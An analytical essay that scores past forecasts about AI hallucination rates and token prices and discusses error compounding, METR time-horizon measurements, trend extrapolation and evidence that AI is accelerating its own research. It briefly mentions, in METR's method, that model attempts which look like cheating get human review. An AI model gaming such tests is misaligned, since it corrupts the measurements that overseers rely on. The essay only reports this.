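|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2023 | Hallucination | None | "much, much better place" | June 2025 | Partly true, a little late |
| Altman, June 2023 | Talk about hallucination | None | People stop talking about it | June 2025 | Failed |
| Metaculus question, June 2023 | Hallucination by OpenAI models | Comparison with GPT-4 at release | Five times less | 30 June 2025 | Did not happen |
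| Bender, August 2023 | Hallucination | None | "fixable" | None | Cannot be scored |
| Suleyman, October 2023 | Hallucination | None | "largely eliminate" | October 2025 | Failed, except on easy tasks |
| Habib, April 2024 | Hallucination | None | Solved | April 2025 | Failed |
| Huang, November 2024 | Trust in answers | None | "largely trust" | "several years" | Still open |
| Marcus, January 2025 | Hallucination | None | "continue to haunt" | End of 2025 | True |

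The test column is the weak point because nobody in the table named a test. Testers published both low and high error rates in the same months, so either side could have claimed to be right.

### Forecasts of cost

Forecasts about cost have been easier to check because prices are public. Appenzeller's rule from November 2024 is that the price per million tokens for equivalent performance, as measured by MMLU, falls by a factor of ten each year. The rule has no end date, and Appenzeller called the future of the trend "very hard to predict" and warned that the decline might slow.

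Two years on, the predicted tenfold yearly fall in price looks about right for performance that people still want to buy, given the later estimates of 5- to 10-fold and 13-fold a year. The prediction probably failed for very weak models, though few people care because few want models that weak. Read literally, it implies that the price of an MMLU score of 42 would fall from 6 cents per million tokens in November 2024 to 0.06 cents in November 2026. If that price instead fell 1.7-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest scores, it would now be about 2 cents, some 35 times higher than predicted.

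People who expected prices to stall were partly right about the most expensive models. Appenzeller noted that OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra costs $50 and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40. List prices for the top models have dropped by a sixth to a third in five years, while customers have gone from buying short replies to buying long chains of reasoning tokens.

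Marcus forecast price wars in March 2024, and he was right then and again in the summer of 2026. He also predicted, with medium confidence, that few companies would adopt OpenAI's o3 at wide scale because of worries about its price and robustness. He didn't say how many companies would count as "few". He also gave two reasons, so low adoption wouldn't show that price was the obstacle.

Most forecasts of rising costs have no dates. Phillips expects AI to become more expensive to provide as borrowing costs rise, and Ord expects most further gains to come from longer, more expensive answers. Both could be right about the newest models while the price of matching last year's performance keeps falling. Nobody has given a dated forecast that the price of a fixed level of performance will rise, which may be the clearest sign that this part of the debate is settled.

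### What surveys of specialists found

The largest relevant survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its presidential panel of 24 researchers collected answers from 475 AI researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). Around 60% disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved (AAAI, 2025).

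The question didn't define "soon" or ask for a year, so the survey has no median date to check. The 60% may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer and only a little over 55% of them, about 260, answered the questions on reasoning.

The sample probably leans towards researchers who doubt that neural networks are enough. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, or based on explicit rules and logic. Research on new kinds of neural network was the most popular proposal for improving factuality, with 73% rating it important or very important. People who work on alternatives to today's models have a professional reason to expect those models to fall short, just as executives have a reason to expect them to succeed.

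Results since then have favoured the 60%, though the models' knowledge has grown quickly. AAAI noted that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, released about a year later, answers 71% correctly and 28% incorrectly.

Smaller panels have been vaguer still. *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (Lynch, 2025) presents forecasts from eight Stanford academics, none of whom gave a number for prices or error rates. James Landay, a computer scientist, came closest to predicting a stall. He spoke of "asymptoting", said the field had reached "some amount of peak data", and expected more work on smaller, better datasets. Julian Nyarko, a law professor, thought that firms and courts might stop asking whether AI can write and start asking how well and at what risk. The Florida Supreme Court's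 2026 rule on accurate citations fits that forecast.

### Facts, definitions and acceptable risk

Only some of these people disagree about facts. Habib and the survey's pessimists made different predictions about how quickly developers would learn to preserve calibration, and later models can show whose was closer. Later evidence can also show whether prices keep falling tenfold a year and whether accurate systems will need a new architecture.

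Other disputes are about what "solved" means. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, a 2025 talk at the University of Hong Kong, Atsushi Suzuki argued that the inevitability of hallucination can't explain the practical problems of language models. If a model made one false statement in every million answers, someone who says "hallucinations will never go away" and someone who says "hallucinations are solved" could both cite it as proof.

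"Cheap" has the same problem. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* argues that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including "time, retries, oversight, and errors". This definition suits a company that sells expensive models, but it is often correct. The standard query from earlier costs 0.08 cents on GPT-5.6 Luna and 3.5 cents on GPT-6 Astra. Suppose that Luna succeeds 90% of the time and Astra 98%, and that each failure costs a dollar of someone's time to fix. The average cost per query is then about 10.1 cents on Luna and 5.5 cents on Astra.

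- Luna: 0.08 + 0.10 × 100 = 10.1 cents
- Astra: 3.5 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.5 cents

The success rates are invented, but the example shows how a forecast about token prices can come true without helping the customer. If Luna became 100 times cheaper, the total would still be 10.0 cents.

The remaining disagreements are about how much error people should accept, which no benchmark will resolve. Shane Orlick, president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools to marketing firms, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because customers liked the unexpected ideas. For Bagler, one invented ingredient could spoil a dish. Bender's complaint was about "proposed use cases", so she and Orlick might agree about marketing copy but disagree about medical advice.

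People can disagree widely about the same mistakes. A report for the Australian government was reissued in September 2025 with corrections to its citations and to its summary of a court case. According to a note in the report, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content". Willison filed the episode under misuse of AI. Someone reading for the recommendations may agree with the note, but a lawyer who relies on the court case won't.

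Human experts make such mistakes too. The AAAI report's chapter on factuality credits SimpleQA to Google, although OpenAI made it. Few readers would dismiss the chapter over that, and an optimist can reasonably ask why a chatbot should meet a higher standard. One reason is that the same model may write millions of answers a day.

### Forecasts that fall due from 2027

Altman's latest forecast about cost is specific enough to check. In January 2026 he suggested that by the end of 2027, systems at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could be roughly 100 times cheaper to run (Tarre, 2026, *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*). GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the cost would have to fall about tenfold a year for two years.

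Published estimates disagree about whether Altman's forecast is likely to come true. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, which gives only a 28-fold drop over two years. Roodman and Bye's average of 13-fold a year gives 169-fold. They also found that the price of a newly reached score falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. If the decline slows evenly between those two rates, the total drop is around 300-fold. GPT-5.2 was new at the start of the forecast period, so the higher figures seem more relevant, and Altman's forecast looks slightly more likely than not to come true.

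The forecast still needs a test. FrontierMath would work, since Epoch AI has published GPT-5.2's score and token use on it. The forecast would succeed if, on 31 December 2027, a buyer could get at least that score for a hundredth of what the run cost in December 2025. "Cheaper to run" could also mean either OpenAI's own costs or the price it charges. Outsiders can see only the price, and a company could meet the target partly by accepting less profit.

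Huang's 2024 forecast that answers people can largely trust were "several years away" should also be possible to judge from about 2027. AA-Omniscience would be a fair test, and the threshold could be a low error rate at a useful level of accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon is already fairly close to giving answers people can largely trust, as it gets only about 5% of the benchmark's deliberately hard questions wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra is much further away because it guesses far more often.

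At Davos in January 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the current paradigm "probably three to five years". He said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use its models, "at least not as the central component of an AI system". The quotation comes from Vulcan Post's *Nobody will use AI models behind ChatGPT within five years*, whose headline omits the qualification. AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) includes it and also reports that he expected new architectures to far exceed what current systems can do.

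One of LeCun's reasons is that a model's errors might accumulate as it writes. He also argues that text alone teaches too little about the physical world. He has worked on alternative architectures for years and left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds them, so he now has both a scientific and a financial stake in the forecast.

The deadline for LeCun's prediction is January 2030, and so far usage has moved in the opposite direction. Whether he proves right will depend on what counts as a "central component". Many products already combine a language model with search tools, memory and programs that check its work, and developers now train the model itself partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. LeCun could call such a system a new paradigm even if its makers still called it a language model with added tools. One way to test the prediction would be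 to measure whether, in January 2030, more than half of business spending on AI assistants goes to systems whose answers come from a model that predicts the next token.

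## How to weigh today's error rates against long-run trends

LeCun worries that errors accumulate over the steps of a job. If each step fails independently with probability e, all n steps succeed with probability (1 − e)^n.

| Chance of error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An error rate that is excellent for one answer can ruin a job that requires a thousand answers. Cutting the error rate tenfold allows a job ten times as long at the same reliability. Whether this relationship belongs in a forecast depends on whether real models' errors accumulate this way.

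### The argument that errors compound

In a 2023 post, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun applied the formula to single tokens, where e is the chance that a token leaves the "tree" of correct answers and n is the length of the answer. He wrote that training can make e smaller, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He proposed a fluent model that isn't autoregressive, meaning it doesn't generate tokens one at a time based on the ones before.

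A reasoning model may write 5,000 tokens to answer one question. Taken literally, the formula implies that to be right 90% of the time, the model could leave the tree of correct answers only about once in 47,000 tokens. The forum reply *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* restates the corollary that halving the error rate only doubles the length of text a model can write coherently.

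The algebra is undisputed, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on Stanford's computer science site, questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption.

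The result is very different if a model can recover from its mistakes. If it goes wrong on 1% of steps but has a 20% chance at each later step of noticing and repairing the mistake, in the long run it is on the right track 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) = 95% of the time, whether the job has 100 steps or 10,000. But if one mistake in twenty is beyond repair, such as a deleted file or an email already sent, LeCun's formula applies to those mistakes with e = 0.05%. The chance of avoiding them is then 95% over 100 steps and 61% over 1,000. For long jobs, the error rate that matters is therefore the rate of unrepaired mistakes.

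Reasoning models can correct some of their own errors. DeepSeek's R1 counts letters correctly because it writes more before answering, which could not help if every extra token were only another chance to go wrong. Models are worse at correcting false facts. In the HalluHard conversations, up to a fifth of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later. A model can catch an arithmetic mistake by redoing the sum, but it can't find out that a remembered date is wrong by rereading its own text.

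### METR's measurements of long tasks

METR's time horizons, which Ord used to estimate the hourly cost of AI work, also allow a test of the formula. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, and relies on estimates where it has no reliable times.
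2. A model with access to tools attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. People review attempts that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success fall steadily with the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

If the log-odds of success are a − b × ln(length), the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/b), so it is always shorter. Both horizons measure task length by the time people need, and models usually finish these tasks several times faster.

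In METR's January 2026 version of the test, the 50% horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record (3.6-fold a year) and every 130.8 days from 2023 on (6.9-fold a year). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours on METR's chart in early 2026. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the test, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

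These data fit LeCun's formula badly. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If its failures were random slips, each attempt at a task of that length would have about a 50% chance of success, and all six attempts would succeed on only about one task in 64. Instead, GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts for about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed on all six for another third. For most tasks, the outcome depended on what the task required rather than on luck.

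The formula also implies that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring gives 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the estimate was 35%. In March the estimates were 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, compared with the 5% that squaring gives. Researchers may hand over long tasks only when those look easy, which could account for part of the gap.

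Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, whereas under LeCun's formula a model that completed 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute ones. By Fithian's estimate, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons may therefore have come from models improving over a range where difficulty hardly changes.

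METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used data from inside two AI companies and found that models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. One reason is that METR's human testers start without context, so a task that takes them two hours may take far less time for an employee who knows the system.

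### Why proofs came before office work

In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. GPT-6 Astra had already scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), also from November, reported that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any of its work tasks.

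Epoch AI introduced the test in October with 11 tasks from its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Graders judge the results as they would a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders of that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

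If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in a month without any task reaching the standard. That's possible because work must be good enough in every respect to reach it. If a report must meet ten independent requirements and has an 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time.

The models' mistakes in the November test were mostly errors of judgment. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. METR had similar results when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

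The difference from mathematics has a lot to do with the cost of checking. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that is wrong 99% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of finding a correct proof in 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500. If each attempt costs $1, a correct answer costs about $101 on average when a program checks each attempt for one cent, and about $6,100 when a $60-an-hour expert spends an hour on each check.

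The checker has to be strict as well as cheap. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. In 100 attempts at a 1% success rate, it will accept on average one good answer and about one bad one, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Lean, the proof checker behind many of the new results, is close to ideal because it accepts a proof only if every line follows by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they meant, but they don't have to read the whole proof. The first version of the Riemann proof had 17.4 million lines. Claude later cut it to 76,000, according to Zvi in *AI #196*.

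The GPT-5 results show that repetition has a limit. A model that always fails a certain task will still fail on the hundredth attempt, so the formula overstates what retries can achieve when attempts fail for the same reason.

Automatic checks help in training too, because reinforcement learning requires a way to tell which answers are right. No automatic check exists for whether a research plan is interesting. Models can't yet do this checking either, since in Epoch AI's test they preferred their own output to better human work.

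Factual claims fall in between. A program can catch an invented package or paper, so users can tolerate a fairly high rate of those errors. When a model cites a real source that doesn't support its claim, even a 5% error rate may be too high if nobody has time to read the source.

### How a trend becomes a date

Suppose a model's error rate on some test fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and a user needs 1%. Two measurements aren't enough to determine when the model will reach 1%, so a forecaster has to assume a shape for the curve. Four reasonable-looking shapes give very different dates.

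| What stays constant from year to year | After 1 more year | After 2 | After 3 | Time until 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drop in points (10 a year) | 10% | 0% | – | 1.9 years |
| The factor on the odds of error (0.583) | 12.7% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 6.0 years |
| The factor on the error rate (0.667) | 13.3% | 8.9% | 5.9% | 7.4 years |
| The factor on the excess over a 5% floor (0.6) | 14.0% | 10.4% | 8.2% | Never |

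If an error rate falls from 30% to 20% in a year, the time it takes to reach 1% depends on how the trend continues. In a straight line, the remaining 19 points take 1.9 years at 10 points a year. If the odds of error keep falling by the same factor, 0.583 (from 30/70 to 20/80), they reach 1/99 in ln(24.75) / ln(1/0.583) = 6.0 years. If the rate itself keeps falling by a third each year, it reaches 1% in ln(20) / ln(1.5) = 7.4 years. If there is a floor at 5%, the rate never gets below it, because only the part above the floor shrinks, from 25 points to 15 and then to 9.

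The straight line is the least plausible of these over more than a year or two, because it soon gives a negative error rate. The second row is a sensible default. It uses odds, as Gundlach and colleagues did in their price regressions.

OpenAI's figures show how much the choice of trend matters. The failure rate on its two-to-four-hour research tasks fell from 77% in March to 54% in October. If it keeps falling by the same number of percentage points each month, it will reach 1% in early 2028. If the odds of failure fall by a constant factor each month instead, it will get there in mid-2029, and if the rate itself falls by a constant factor, in 2033.

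More measurements would help, but slowly. On a test with 3,000 questions, the margin of error at a 13% error rate is about 1.2 percentage points either way. One more year of data could rule out the straight line, but it couldn't separate the other three. Similarly, METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

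A quicker check is to examine the remaining errors. If successive models fail on different questions, the error rate can probably keep falling. A floor is more likely if every model fails on the same questions, more spending doesn't help, and experts disagree about the answers. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed. Part of the gap below perfect reliability closes when the model gets more context, and part comes from ambiguity in the task. An office could therefore lower its own error floor by supplying better documents and asking clearer questions. A model that is allowed to abstain can also keep its false answers below such a floor by answering fewer questions.

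### Tests that run out of hard questions

Sometimes the floor comes from the test. Because of SimpleQA's faulty questions, even a model that knew every answer would seem stuck near 3%.

METR's estimates become less certain as models approach the top of its test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models completed almost all of them. With so few failures left, each task strongly affected the result, and the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to a March 2026 METR note, correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR warns on its method page that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

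A saturated test can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, which implied faster growth than the long-run trend. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. But the confidence interval for that result contained her whole forecast range of 15 to 40 hours, so the test could no longer measure how far off she had been.

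When models improve, test builders write harder questions, and error rates go up again, as they did on AA-Omniscience. A chart that joins the old test to the new one would make it look as if models never improve.

### Users who expect more

People's opinions of AI answers are an even less reliable guide to the trend. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024 and cover only pairs of models whose versions never changed.

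For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that visitors had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Visitors had become harder to satisfy, both because the same voters grew harsher over time and because people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. They hadn't become worse judges, since in 2024 they picked the stronger model as often at the end as at the start.

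Chen and colleagues also tested other explanations. The rise persisted when they controlled for the language and difficulty of the questions, among models with publicly available weights, and in the periods between changes to the website. They identified voters by network address, which is imperfect, and their data end in 2024, so today's rate could be different.

Over those 15 months, the models on the site improved so much that an average model from the end would have scored about 78% against an average model from the beginning. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, going from 19.4% to 20.6%. A survey that asked users whether AI answers were good enough might therefore have shown no improvement.

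The kind of accuracy people expect also changes, and in a year or two "accurate" may mean something that nobody tests now. In November 2026, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* said the remaining unevenness of the best models was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", but that same month Artificial Analysis measured a guess rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A skilled user with a different model and different tasks can honestly report that the problem has gone.

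Chen and colleagues used a fairly simple correction. They used votes on other unchanged pairs to estimate how much harsher voters had become, then subtracted that from the votes on the model in question. The average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company that surveys its staff about an AI tool could do much the same by including a few answers from an old model in each survey.

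### Whether AI speeds up its own improvement

All the curves above assume that the pace of research stays the same. If AI systems do more of the research, the pace could rise, and the dates predicted from past trends would be too late.

The strongest evidence for this comes from Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and published their findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its estimate was about 80%, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026)

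Outsiders can't check the most important part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted it as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic started behind its rivals, and Naam thinks much of the speed-up came from catching up. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the speed-up.

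The result also depends on which models the chart includes. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Buyers can't use those models yet, so a faster trend inside the company would reach them later.

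OpenAI's internal figures show that AI's help with research is still uneven. Its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35% of tasks launching them and 25% of tasks writing inference code. OpenAI concluded that people remain a core part of its research.

Steps that still need people could slow the rest. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. Even without bottlenecks, a large contribution from AI might only keep progress on its old trend if each advance is harder to find than the one before.

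If the 1.9-fold pace is real, lasts, and applies to the error rate in the four-curve example, the straight line reaches 1% after 1.0 year instead of 1.9, the falling-odds curve after 3.1 years instead of 6.0, and the constant-factor curve after 3.9 years instead of 7.4. The curve with a floor still never reaches 1%. Nearly doubling the pace therefore matters less than the choice of curve.

The speed-up also probably doesn't apply equally to every cause of error. Anthropic's index summarises benchmark scores, and benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to grade. The number of obscure facts a model can recall depends mostly on its size, and METR found no acceleration in the growth of training compute. How often a model guesses depends largely on what its developer rewards. Faster research would probably improve reasoning, the use of search tools and a model's judgment of its own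 confidence more than unaided recall.

### Judging a new forecast

1. Write down the quantity, test, threshold and date. If the forecaster left one out, choose the most natural reading and note that it is yours.
2. Find out who checks the answers and what a check costs. With a cheap, strict check, a high error rate may be good enough already. If nobody repairs mistakes, use (1 − e)^n for the length of the whole job.
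3. Look for at least three results on the same version of the test under the same settings. Distrust the trend if the best models are close to the maximum score, and ignore changes in user satisfaction unless the survey includes an unchanged model for comparison.
4. Work out the date on a straight line, with steadily falling odds and with a constant factor. A forecast earlier than the straight-line date needs a specific reason why progress will speed up.
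5. Ask what causes the remaining errors. Missing facts, guessing and outdated documents have different remedies, and a fall in one doesn't imply a fall in the others.
6. If the forecast relies on AI speeding up research, divide the remaining time by 1.5 and by 2.8, the ends of METR's interval for Anthropic, and see whether your decision would change.
7. Apply the forecast to the models you can actually buy, at a price you would pay, and put the date in a calendar so that you can score it.
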